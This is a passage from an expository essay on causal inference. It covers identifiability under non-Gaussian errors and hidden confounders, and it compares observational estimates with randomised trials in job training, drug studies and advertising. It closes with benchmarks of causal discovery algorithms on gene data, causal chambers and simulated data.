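The proof shows that models with Y → X cannot come arbitrarily close to a model with X → Y. If a sequence of them did, a subsequence would have coefficients that converge, because the coefficients are bounded. Its limit would be a linear model with the arrow reversed and independent errors that produced exactly the same distribution as the true model. As the example with uniform noise showed, no such model exists when the true errors are non-Gaussian. With enough data, a method can therefore rule out the wrong direction before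 giving an answer, and so avoid the flips.

This does not contradict the flipping theorem, which assumes that the method also converges in linear Gaussian models. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that methods of this kind avoid retractions because they return no answer until the departure from the Gaussian case is detectable. When many small influences add up to an almost Gaussian error, detecting the departure may take more data than anyone has.

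Whether there is an arrow is not decidable, because a very weak arrow can be hard to distinguish from no arrow, just as a tiny mean can be hard to distinguish from zero. But a method can still be progressive, meaning that as the sample grows, its chance of returning the true answer never falls by more than a small chosen amount. Lin credits this standard to Genin's doctoral thesis. In LiNGAM models without unmeasured confounders, there are progressive methods for jointly determining whether there is an arrow and which way it points.

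Given faithfulness, they also exist for finding the equivalence class in linear Gaussian and discrete models. This is compatible with the flipping theorem because a method can be right about an arrow while being wrong about the graph. In the model that needed ten billion observations, PC correctly concluded at 1,000 observations that X causes Y, but it had missed several other arrows. When it later reversed the arrow between X and Y, it lost a correct conclusion about them but not a correct graph, because it had never found one.

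### What hidden confounders take away

If there may be unmeasured confounders, non-Gaussian errors reveal much less. Return to the smoking model, with non-Gaussian variables and the confounder Z missing from the data:

X = 0.9·Z + N, Y = 0.73·X − 0.8·Z + error

Here smoking has an effect of 0.73 on disease. But we could equally treat 0.9·Z as the ordinary variation in smoking and N as the hidden confounder. The second equation then becomes

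Y = −0.16·X + 0.89·N + error

Apart from rounding, both models give the same X and Y for every person, but smoking causes disease in one and prevents it in the other. Both models are faithful, so even an unlimited sample can't determine the sign of the effect.

X affects Y in both versions. In general, if two faithful linear non-Gaussian models produce the same distribution, each measured variable is upstream of the same measured variables in both. Here, a model is faithful if every variable has a non-zero total effect on everything downstream of it. This result requires faithfulness. If the effect of smoking were about 0.89, the second version would have no arrow from X to Y, and only faithfulness would rule out the first version, where Z's two influences on disease would cancel.

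Genin proved that some method converges, as the sample grows, to the right answer about which of two measured variables, if either, causes the other. He also proved that no such method can keep its chance of inferring the wrong direction below a small bound at every sample size. The theorem assumes faithful linear models without causal loops, independent non-Gaussian errors, and bounded coefficients, and it allows any finite number of hidden variables.

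The counterexample starts with a model in which X causes Y:

X = U₁ + (G₁ + G₂), Y = X + U₂ + (G₁ − G₂)

All four terms are independent. G₁ and G₂ are Gaussian with equal variances, and U₁ and U₂ are non-Gaussian. The error in X is U₁ + G₁ + G₂, and the error in Y is U₂ + G₁ − G₂. Both errors are non-Gaussian, and they are independent of each other because G₁ + G₂ and G₁ − G₂ are independent. So the model is an ordinary LiNGAM model without confounders.

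Adding up the terms gives Y = U₁ + U₂ + 2·G₁. We can therefore also write

X = Y − G₁ − U₂ + G₂

In this version Y causes X, and G₁ and U₂ are hidden confounders. The assumptions exclude it because G₁ and G₂ are Gaussian and the influence of U₂ on X cancels exactly. But the model becomes acceptable if we add a tiny non-Gaussian term to each of G₁ and G₂ and change the coefficient on U₂ from −1 to −0.999. These changes leave the data almost unchanged, and we can make them as small as we like. Any method that eventually concludes that X causes Y in the original model will therefore probably draw the same conclusion at the same sample size in some models where Y causes X, so the flips return.

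Genin suggests three ways to restore the bound. Two of them, strong faithfulness and keeping the errors a minimum distance from Gaussian, would rule out many plausible models. The third works because the counterexample needs errors with a Gaussian component, meaning that they are the sum of a Gaussian variable and something independent of it. Direction becomes decidable again if no weighted sum of the errors has such a component and the number of hidden variables has a known upper limit. Bounded errors meet the condition about components, and most real quantities are bounded in some way. But a bounded error can still look almost Gaussian, so the method may again give no answer for a very long time.

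Under the same assumptions, and with continuous distributions, a method can at least establish that the data require a hidden variable while keeping its chance of a false alarm below any chosen bound.

### Convergence almost everywhere

Linear equations are a strong assumption, and many variables in medicine and the social sciences are categorical. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (Lin and Zhang, 2018) covers any finite set of categorical variables. Lin and Zhang make the Markov assumption and assume independent observations of all the variables, but they do not assume faithfulness. The aim is to find the equivalence class of the true graph.

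No method can do this in every case, because an unfaithful model may have the same distribution as a faithful model with a different graph. Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, gives an example with three yes-or-no variables, X, Y and Z. Y affects Z in the first graph, while in the second Z affects Y, and X and Z are independent. Lin fixes every probability except p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chances that Z = 1 for three combinations of X and Y. The possible models with the first graph then fill a cube, and those with the second form a flat slice through it, where p₃ = p₁/4 + p₂.

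The point (1/2, 3/4, 7/8) is on the slice, so both graphs can produce it. A policy that forced Y to be 0 would raise the chance that Z = 0 from 30 to 62.5 percent if the first graph is true, and leave it at 30 percent if the second is. Any conclusion a method draws from data like these will be wrong for one of the two graphs.

The usual algorithms choose the second graph everywhere on the slice. The standard defence is that they fail only on a negligible part of the cube. Lin replies that the same is true of infinitely many other policies. For example, a method could choose the first graph at this one point and the second graph everywhere else on the slice. It would fail at one point of the second graph's slice and succeed at one more point of the cube.

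Lin and Zhang rule out such methods by asking for three things together:

- **Convergence almost everywhere.** The method converges on the truth except in a set of models that is nowhere dense, meaning that every region of models, however small, contains a smaller region free of exceptions.
- **A maximal domain.** No other method converges in all the same models and in some others too.
- **Local uniformity.** Wherever the method converges, one sample size is enough for all sufficiently similar models with the same causal structure.

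Testing whether a mean is zero shows what local uniformity adds. If the true mean is 0.01, about 314,000 draws give at least 80 percent power for every mean between 0.005 and 0.015. The same sample size therefore still works if the true mean is slightly different. But the researcher still doesn't know what sample size is required, because it depends on the unknown mean.

Lin and Zhang prove that some method meets all three conditions. They also prove that any such method converges in every faithful model and fails in every unfaithful model that has the same distribution as a faithful one. Lin's proof for the cube starts by supposing that a method converges on the first graph at some point of the slice. By local uniformity, it also does so at all nearby points of the cube, including those on the slice. But convergence almost everywhere requires it to converge on the second graph at some of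 those points on the slice when the second graph is true. The data have the same distribution there whichever graph is true, so the method can't do both.

They also work out in general which models a method has to give up. A method must fail on a model if another graph could produce the same distribution and entails more of that distribution's independences. This happens in a version of the thermostat example with categorical variables, where the true graph entails no independences and the wrong one entails that window and temperature are independent.

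Lin argues from this that researchers can use the ordinary algorithms without believing in faithfulness. When a problem is too hard for the highest standards, we should insist on the highest one that some method can meet. Here that standard is convergence in all the faithful models, which PC and GES are designed to achieve.

The obvious objection is that the truth may be one of the exceptions. A researcher studying a thermostat, or the sea slugs that Andersen describes, is not helped by a method that works almost everywhere else. A method that works "almost everywhere" may even be likely to fail, since the exceptions can have a high probability even when they form a nowhere dense set.

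Lin replies that no method can avoid the problem the objection raises, because every method has to fail in one model of each indistinguishable pair. A possible failure is therefore not a reason to prefer a different method. In *Convergence to the Truth*, Lin adds that we should judge a method by what it guarantees across all the possibilities that the researcher's background assumptions leave open, not by whether it happens to succeed in the actual world. The appropriate standard also depends on those assumptions. Someone who knows that a thermostat is at work faces a different problem, and the theorem doesn't require them to ignore that knowledge.

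This is a good way to decide which method to use, but not whether to believe its output. If two graphs fit the data equally well and a policy would be useless under one of them, the fact that every method must sometimes choose wrongly is no evidence that the method has chosen the right graph in this case. The three conditions also don't remove Carnap's worry about the short run, since a method that meets them would still meet them if it began by drawing arrows at random. Lin and Zhang present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a good method, and leave room for further requirements.

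The table lists the standards. Every one except convergence almost everywhere also requires convergence in all the models that the assumptions allow.

| Standard | What it promises | Where some method can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform consistency | One sample size, known in advance, is enough for every allowed model | Equivalence classes under strong faithfulness; effects when the time order is known and the confounders are measured |
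| Statistical decidability | The chance of a wrong answer is below a chosen bound at every sample size, but an answer may take an unknown time | Direction of an existing arrow in linear non-Gaussian models without unmeasured confounders |
| Progressiveness | The chance of the true answer never falls by more than a chosen amount | Presence and direction of an arrow in the same models; equivalence classes in faithful linear Gaussian or discrete models |
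| Fewest retractions | No more changes of mind in the worst case than any convergent method must make | Faithful linear Gaussian or discrete models |
| Almost everywhere and locally uniform | Convergence outside a negligible set, with one unknown sample size for similar models | Equivalence classes of categorical variables, all measured, without faithfulness |
| Pointwise consistency | Eventual convergence at an unknown speed | Equivalence classes in faithful models; which variable is upstream in faithful linear non-Gaussian models with hidden confounders |

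## Is the effect reliably estimated once the common causes are measured?

Epidemiologists and economists usually pick a treatment and a later outcome, so they know the time order, and seldom use an algorithm to find the causal graph. They list the variables that might affect both the treatment and the outcome, measure them and adjust for them. This works only if the list is complete. Economists call that assumption unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same measured characteristics, who gets the treatment is as good as random.

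### Comparing like with like

Suppose X is a treatment, Y is recovery, and Z, the severity of the illness, is the only confounder. To find the effect of an intervention on X, we delete the factor P(x | z) from the Markov factorisation, which leaves P(z)P(y | x, z). The effect is therefore

effect = Σ P(Z=z) × [P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) − P(Y=1 | X=0, Z=z)]

where Σ means adding up over every value z. In words, we take the difference in recovery rates among equally ill patients, then average these differences, weighting each group by its share of the population. Here is an example with 1,000 patients:

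| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 90 of 100 recover | 320 of 400 recover |
| Severely ill | 200 of 400 recover | 40 of 100 recover |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Overall, treated patients recover less often than untreated patients, because doctors mostly treat the severely ill. Within each severity group, the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher for treated patients, so the adjusted effect is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

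The formula works only if every group includes both treated and untreated people, a condition known as overlap. If doctors treated every severely ill patient, the data could not show how such patients fare without treatment. Researchers also have to avoid adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed, because doing so can remove part of the effect they want to measure.

Robins and colleagues proved that the estimate is uniformly consistent when Z has only a few values. Suppose that half the patients are severely ill, and that between 10 and 90 percent of each half get the treatment. Then about 4,300 patients are enough to bring the estimate within 5 percentage points of the true effect with 95 percent probability, whatever the true effect is. Near-cancellations don't make the estimate less reliable, because the formula compares only people with the same Z.

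### More groups than people

Real studies have many confounders. Twenty yes-or-no confounders divide the population into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people leaves at least 99 percent of the groups empty. If the groups are equally common, only about 48 pairs of people in the sample share a group. If half the people get the treatment, about 24 of those pairs contain one treated and one untreated person. More than 9,900 people then have nobody in their group to be compared with. Real groups are not equally common, so more people have a match, but rarely enough for a reliable estimate.

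Researchers therefore use models. A linear regression with 20 confounders replaces about two million unknown recovery rates (two for each group) with 22 coefficients by assuming that each confounder adds the same amount to the outcome regardless of the values of the others. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate may stay wrong no matter how large the sample is.

Another approach is to adjust for the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the confounders. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes a key result from 1983: if adjusting for all the confounders is enough, so is adjusting for this single number. But researchers first have to estimate the score, which can differ in each of the million groups.

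In 1997 Robins and the statistician Ya'acov Ritov proved that the difficulty is one of principle. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* that with just one continuous confounder, no estimator of the average effect is uniformly consistent without further assumptions, even if researchers have measured every confounder and overlap holds.

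Suppose Z is a blood measurement recorded to many decimal places, and divide its range into 10 million bins. In each bin, the chance of treatment and the chance of recovery are either both 0.1 or both 0.9, with no pattern to which bins are which. The treatment has no effect, but overall, 82 percent of treated people recover and 18 percent of untreated people do. Only comparing people from the same bin could show that Z explains the difference, and in a sample of 1,000, the chance that any two people share a bin is about 5 percent. If no two people do, the sample looks just like one from a population where Z is irrelevant and the treatment raises the recovery rate by 64 points.

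A large enough sample would fill these bins, but the same sample would be too small if the bins were made narrow enough. A discrete confounder causes the same problem if its number of values grows with the sample. Robins and colleagues concluded that even measuring everything that happened before the treatment and the outcome would not solve the problem unless researchers also had substantive prior knowledge.

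Often, little knowledge is needed. Suppose Z is age, and the chance of recovery, with or without treatment, changes by at most 1 percentage point per year of age. Grouping people by year of age then distorts the estimated effect by at most 2 percentage points. There are fewer than 100 groups, so we again know a sample size that is enough. This smoothness assumption serves the same purpose as the threshold λ in strong faithfulness, but a doctor can judge it far more easily than a minimum size for every partial correlation in a graph.

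Smoothness helps less as confounders multiply. Dividing each of 20 continuous confounders into ten bands makes 10²⁰ groups. Researchers then need stronger assumptions, for example that only a few of the confounders matter. Aronow and colleagues expect particular trouble where software assigns the treatment, because its rule may depend on many inputs and change abruptly with small differences in them. (Experimenters avoid the whole problem because they set the propensity score themselves.)

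### Assuming nothing about confounding

Suppose we make no assumptions about the confounders. Half of a population has X = 1, and the chance that Y = 1 is 0.6 in that half and 0.4 in the other half. As with the two-variable table at the start, we have seen only half the population at each setting of X, and the other half could respond in any way. The chance that Y = 1 would be between 0.3 and 0.8 if we set X to 1 for everybody, and between 0.2 and 0.7 if we set X to 0. The effect is therefore between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

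These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. When X and Y are yes-or-no variables, the upper limit is the share of people for whom X and Y are equal (0.6 here), and the lower limit is minus the share for whom they differ (−0.4). The range is therefore always 1 wide, half as wide as the range of −1 to 1 possible before seeing any data. It always includes zero, so the data alone never determine the effect's sign.

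Unlike the effect itself, these limits depend only on proportions in the observed population. A sample of 10,000 people estimates each limit to within about 1 percentage point with 95 percent probability, whatever the confounding. The uniform guarantee is therefore available to anyone willing to accept such a wide range.

Weak assumptions can narrow the range. If X never prevents Y in anyone, the effect can't be negative, so it is between 0 and 0.6. If the people with X = 1 were already at least as prone to Y as the others, the effect is at most the observed difference of 0.2. Together, these assumptions put the effect between 0 and 0.2. Someone studying a dangerous exposure that mostly unhealthy people encounter might accept both.

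### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. With it, researchers don't have to assume either that their list of confounders is complete or that anything might be missing from it.

Suppose a hidden yes-or-no trait raises the chance that Y = 1 by the same amount whether X is 0 or 1. It then adds to the observed difference an amount equal to that increase times the difference in how common the trait is between the two groups. Starting from the observed difference of 0.2:

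| Trait more common when X = 1 by | Trait raises the chance of Y = 1 by | Effect of X that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 points | 0.18 |
| 20 points | 50 points | 0.10 |
| 40 points | 50 points | 0 |
| 50 points | 60 points | −0.10 |

The researcher then has to argue which rows are realistic. If the trait can shift the difference by at most 0.05 in either direction, the effect is between 0.15 and 0.25, and an ordinary calculation gives the sample size needed to estimate that range. This guarantee depends on the limit of 0.05, which can't be determined from the data. Researchers often compare the hypothetical trait with the confounders they measured, which is informative if the unmeasured ones are similar.

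The method is most persuasive when the association is very strong. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues applied similar reasoning to smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. A hidden trait could explain the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody knew of such a trait. Few associations in modern epidemiology or economics are nearly that strong.

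### Job training

Comparing an adjusted observational estimate with a randomised trial of the same question can show how well the adjustment worked. The economist Robert LaLonde made the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986, using the National Supported Work programme. The programme randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and former drug addicts, to up to a year of work training or to a control group. Among 722 men, training raised 1978 earnings by an average of $886.

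LaLonde then set the control group aside and compared the trained men with men from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). Imbens and Xu reproduce the estimates, some of which are below:

| Comparison group | Unadjusted | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Adjusted for all measured variables, including 1975 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
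| Trial controls | $886 | $798 | $662 |
| PSID (2,490 men) | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | −$1,228 |
| CPS (15,922 men) | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | −$805 |

Adjustment removed most of the gap, but a researcher without the trial would still have had no reason to think training helped. The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975 they earned an average of about $19,000 in the PSID and $14,000 in the CPS, compared with $3,000 in the trial.

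In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a far more hopeful conclusion. They kept only the trial participants whose 1974 earnings were also known, and used propensity scores to select similar men from the surveys. Their estimates came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for this subgroup.

Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with nine methods of adjustment, including recent ones based on machine learning. With the CPS, all nine gave positive estimates for the Dehejia–Wahba men, and several were close to the trial's $1,794. With the PSID, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Dropping people who had no counterpart in the other group brought the estimates much closer to one another, but not always to the trial's. In the trimmed PSID sample, every method gave a negative estimate where the trial gave $306, although the samples were too small for the differences to be statistically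 significant. For LaLonde's original sample of men, most estimates from the modern methods were also negative.

They also ran a placebo test, which estimates the effect of a treatment on something it cannot have affected. Training began after 1975, so its effect on 1975 earnings must be zero. The trial data gave an estimate of roughly zero. With survey data, all the methods gave large negative effects, even after trimming, so the trainees differed from similar-looking survey men in some way not captured by the remaining variables. This suggests that the good match with the CPS was partly luck. The average also hid large errors in the estimates for different kinds of trainee, which ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS comparison, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data.

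A placebo test needs no trial, so researchers can use it when they have only observational data. Imbens and Xu's favourable example, a study of how lottery winnings affect earnings, had six years of earnings from before the win and passed the test. A study can pass even if a common cause is unmeasured. But the people in this study differed mainly in how many tickets they bought and whether they answered the survey, and a long earnings history probably captures much of what matters about both.

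### Drug trials

LaLonde's result concerns a single programme. In RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded largely by the US Food and Drug Administration, Wang and Schneeweiss used insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials as closely as they could (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). For each trial, they chose patients who met the entry criteria and had just started one of the two drugs, matched them on propensity scores built from more than 100 characteristics, and counted the same outcome. They registered each plan publicly before looking at the outcomes.

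Most of the results are hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.80 for heart attacks means that patients on the new drug have them at 80 percent of the rate in the comparison group. The correlation between the trials' results and the database results was 0.82. The database estimate fell inside the trial's 95 percent confidence interval in 66 percent of cases. The estimate from an exact repeat of a trial with the same number of patients would fall inside that interval about 83 percent of the time.

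The individual results show what adjustment did:

| Trial | Trial result | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI (diabetes) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT (lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In the first two cases, adjustment removed most of the error. It removed about half in SAVOR-TIMI and little in IMPACT, and it made the PARADIGM-HF estimate slightly worse. A regulator relying on the database would have seen no benefit from a heart failure drug that cut deaths and hospital admissions by a fifth in that trial.

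Wang and Schneeweiss then divided the pairs by how closely they had been able to copy the trial using the records. Among the 16 closer copies, the correlation was 0.93 and 88 percent of the estimates fell inside the trial's interval. Among the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 50 percent. They made this division after seeing the results, so it may make the method look more reliable than it is.

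Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS*, looked for specific causes in 29 of the pairs. The gaps between trial and database were about 1.9 times as spread out as chance would produce. Three features of the trials accounted for almost all of the excess:

- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance records do not show which drugs patients received.
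- Patients had to stop an existing treatment on entering the trial, which rarely happens in ordinary care.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stop taking such drugs too soon.

In all three situations, the database study answers a somewhat different question from the trial, so their results can differ even if adjustment worked. But Heyard and colleagues picked these features by comparing 1,024 combinations on only 29 pairs, so a good fit could easily have arisen by chance.

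A larger review supports the general pattern but not the near-complete explanation. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 pairs of trials and observational emulations from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the paired estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial more closely. On average, the observational estimates were neither higher nor lower than the trial estimates. But the best model of the mismatches explained only about 10 percent of their variation, and stopping an existing treatment made no difference to the size of the mismatch.

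Nearly all of these researchers could look up the trial's result before they began, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. Predictions made in advance are a fairer test. Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) give database predictions for seven trials that were still running at the time, six of which now have results:

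| Trial | Database prediction | Trial result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) |
| CAROLINA | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) |
| SEPRA | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) |
| GRADE | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) |

Four of the six predictions fell inside the corresponding trial's interval. The SOUL prediction is the most impressive, because the unadjusted database figure was 0.54. The PRONOUNCE prediction is weak evidence, because the trial stopped early and its interval would have included almost any prediction. The predictions for GRADE and COBRRA-VTE missed. The researchers had rated their copy of GRADE as poor but their copy of COBRRA-VTE as close, so copying a trial closely does not guarantee an accurate prediction.

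Some mismatches look like ordinary confounding. Routine care has no placebos, so researchers have to imitate a placebo group with patients on some other drug. Patients on an expensive new drug may be richer, and so healthier, than those on a cheap old one, and insurance records contain little about wealth. This could explain why the drug in SAVOR-TIMI looked protective in the database but made no difference in the trial.

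### Advertising

More data about each person has not made the effects of advertising easy to estimate. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of about 7.3 million users each. In each experiment, Facebook randomly chose some users who could not be shown the ads. The paper's observational estimates ignored this control group and compared users who saw an ad with users who could have seen it but didn't.

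They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how each user would respond. One method grouped users by propensity score. The other, double machine learning, combines a model of who sees the ad with a model of who buys, in a way that makes small errors in either model matter less. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage increase in an outcome due to the ads:

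| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the typical effect on purchases almost fivefold. Across all outcomes, its estimate differed significantly from the experiment's in about 75 percent of cases. Because the data cover millions of users, sampling error can't explain these differences, and a larger sample would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

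Facebook decides who sees an ad by running an auction each time a space becomes available, and it favours users who seem likely to respond. Gordon and colleagues blame missing data more than poor models, because platforms do not usually keep the details of each auction. Their explanation is plausible, but their comparison can't rule out the problem that Robins and Ritov identified. With thousands of characteristics and a complicated rule for assigning ads, adjustment might be too hard even with a complete record.

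### Where observational estimates come close

The successes tend to compare people who were already alike, such as patients starting either of two drugs for the same illness, which leaves fewer differences to adjust for. Trainees, by contrast, differ from the average working man, and ad auctions seek out likely buyers, so people who see an ad were already more likely to buy than those who don't. It also helps to have measured the outcome several times before treatment, and to define the start of treatment as a trial would. Wang and colleagues cite a Swedish study that copied a trial's design and matched its hazard ratio of about 0.96, whereas conventional analyses that mishandled the timing reversed the result.

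Most published studies take less care than this. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* uses 29 earlier reviews to compare trials of drugs with ordinary observational studies. On average the two kinds of study agreed closely, but 43 percent of the comparisons showed what the paper calls extreme differences. In nearly 18 percent of the comparisons, the results differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues also mention 16 comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial. Those observational studies markedly exaggerated the benefits of treatment.

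RCT-DUPLICATE's choice of trials favours the method. Wang and Schneeweiss accepted a trial only if the records contained its main variables, matching could balance the important confounders, and there were enough patients. The success rate among such trials is weak evidence of how well the method works on questions that would have failed these checks. The advertising study is less selective, though it covers only advertisers who chose to run experiments.

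A deeper limitation is that these comparisons exist only where somebody could run a trial. Observational data matter most where nobody can, and those estimates go unchecked. In the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy slides, Wang and Schneeweiss propose a way to extend these comparisons slightly beyond existing trials. A researcher first imitates a completed trial, such as one of a blood thinner after hip replacement, and notes how far the database estimate is from the trial's. The researcher then studies the same drug after knee replacement and corrects the new estimate for a similar error. This amounts to a sensitivity analysis that takes the size of the confounding from a real case. It assumes the error is about the same in both settings, which Wang and Schneeweiss call untestable. The assumption is easier to believe for hip and knee replacements than for two different diseases.

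## How well have discovery algorithms predicted real interventions?

Comparisons with randomised trials test how well researchers adjust for confounders once they have chosen a treatment and an outcome. A discovery algorithm also has to work out the causal graph. The most direct test is to give it observational data, use its output to predict what an intervention would do, and then carry out the intervention. Biologists can repeat this test many times by disabling one gene after another and measuring how thousands of others respond.

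### Yeast genes

Marloes Maathuis and colleagues tested IDA, a method that combines the PC algorithm with regression, in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (2010). They used it to estimate possible effects from 63 measurements of the activity of 5,360 yeast genes, taken with no genes disabled. Separate experiments had disabled 231 genes one at a time, which gave measured effects for about 1.2 million pairs of genes. The researchers checked whether the pairs that IDA ranked highest had large measured effects.

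For comparison, they also ranked the pairs at random and with the lasso and the elastic net, two forms of regression that set many small coefficients to zero. For a given number of false positives, IDA found more of the large effects than either regression method.

The conditions should have been hard for PC. With 63 observations, a test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power only for correlations above about 0.35, and 5,360 genes form about 14.4 million pairs. Genes also affect one another through proteins, which the data did not include. Evidently, an algorithm can be useful even when its assumptions fail and no theorem guarantees its results.

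But the test assessed IDA's ranking, and the published comparison covers only the top of it, at most about 5,000 of the 1.2 million pairs. A list with many wrong suggestions can still help a biologist choose which gene to disable next if it is better than the alternatives, but it isn't enough for someone who needs the size of one particular effect. IDA's estimates also came without a measure of uncertainty. A later version repeats the analysis on random subsets of the data and favours genes that keep ranking highly, which makes the ranking more stable.

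### Proteins and gene perturbations

In 2005 Karen Sachs and colleagues published a data set that researchers have used to test discovery methods ever since. They measured 11 signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells, and treated some batches with chemicals that activated or blocked particular molecules. The network they learned largely matched the pathways biologists already knew. In a new experiment, they also confirmed a less familiar arrow in the network, from the protein Erk to Akt, another protein.

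This was an important early success, but the algorithm also learned from the interventions, so it was not a test of observational data alone. The data set also has weaknesses as a benchmark. In *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025) note that other researchers later challenged the network that many studies treat as the truth. They add that an intervention may act on more than one variable. For example, a chemical meant to block one protein may affect others. And because the 11 molecules form only 55 pairs and researchers have reused the data for two decades, it is easy to tune a method, deliberately or not, until it gives the expected answer.

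*CausalBench* (2022) scores methods against the measured effects of interventions, so it doesn't need an agreed network of gene interactions. It uses more than 400,000 measurements of single cells in which biologists had perturbed a gene. If a method predicts that gene A affects gene B, the benchmark checks whether B's activity differs between cells with and without a perturbation of A. It also estimates how often a method misses effects that the perturbations reveal.

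On these data, methods derived from causal theory did no better than other methods, whereas IDA had an advantage in yeast. Methods that learned from interventions also did no better than those that used only observational data. This is surprising, because interventions provide information about the direction of causation that observational data may lack. The most likely explanation is that the methods used this information poorly. The same methods had performed differently on simulated data, so a good score there was a poor guide to performance on real cells.

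*The CausalBench challenge* (Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to infer gene networks from perturbation data. Better entries would be useful to biologists, but they would not show that observational data are enough, because the entrants had data from interventions.

### A machine with a known graph

Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann (2025) instead built machines whose causal structure they knew. One of these "causal chambers" is a light tunnel, where the settings affect the light sensors' readings but not the other way around.

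Jahn and colleagues used 10,000 measurements from the tunnel, covering five settings and six sensors, to test their m-conservative PC algorithm, which is designed to limit false discoveries. They compared it, with m = 1, to PC, conservative PC and GES, varying how readily each algorithm added arrows. They plotted precision (one minus the false discovery rate) against recall (one minus the rate of missed discoveries). Their algorithm was competitive with the older ones on the area under this curve.

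The algorithm avoided wrong causal directions by leaving many undecided. Jahn and colleagues suggest treating its output as a starting point, and estimate that intervening on just two variables would resolve most of the ambiguity.

The test does not confirm the algorithm's error bound. The bound assumes linear equations, but some of the tunnel's sensors respond non-linearly to its settings. To trace the whole curve, Jahn and colleagues also had to use significance levels above 1, where the bound no longer limits the number of errors. Part of the graph is artificial, because a computer drew the five settings from a nearly linear Gaussian model, and only the arrows into the sensors represent physical effects. The tunnel is therefore a good test of how well algorithms work on data from real instruments, but a much weaker test of how well they handle the hidden confounders that concern epidemiologists.

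### A clue in the simulations

Because real systems with known graphs are scarce, researchers mostly test discovery algorithms on simulated data. They draw a random graph and random coefficients, generate a sample, and count the mistakes in the graph the algorithm returns. In 2021 Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed that the variance of variables simulated in the usual way tends to rise along the causal order, which reveals much of the graph.

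Variance tends to increase from cause to effect. Suppose every error has variance 1 and a variable has one cause, with coefficient b. Its variance is then b² times the variance of its cause, plus 1. If the coefficients are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, b² averages 1.75, so the variances along a chain of four variables average 1, 2.75, 5.8 and 11.2. Sorting the variables by variance can therefore recover much of the causal order, and regressing each variable on those before it can then find the arrows.

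In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. The same temperatures have 3.24 times the variance in Fahrenheit that they have in Celsius, but changing the scale doesn't change what causes what. Standardising the data, so that every variable has variance 1, removes variance as a clue to causal direction and leaves all the correlations unchanged.

Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, measured the difference this makes. The results below are averages over ten simulated data sets, each with ten variables and 2,000 observations. Graph errors are the arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. Intervention errors are the ordered pairs of variables, out of 90, for which the learned graph gives the wrong intervention distribution.

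| Method | Graph errors, original data | Graph errors, standardised | Intervention errors, original data | Intervention errors, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| GES | 13.8 | 13.8 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 | 1.8 | 60.5 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 30.7 | 8.4 | 54.5 |
| Sorting by explained variance | 20.2 | 20.2 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
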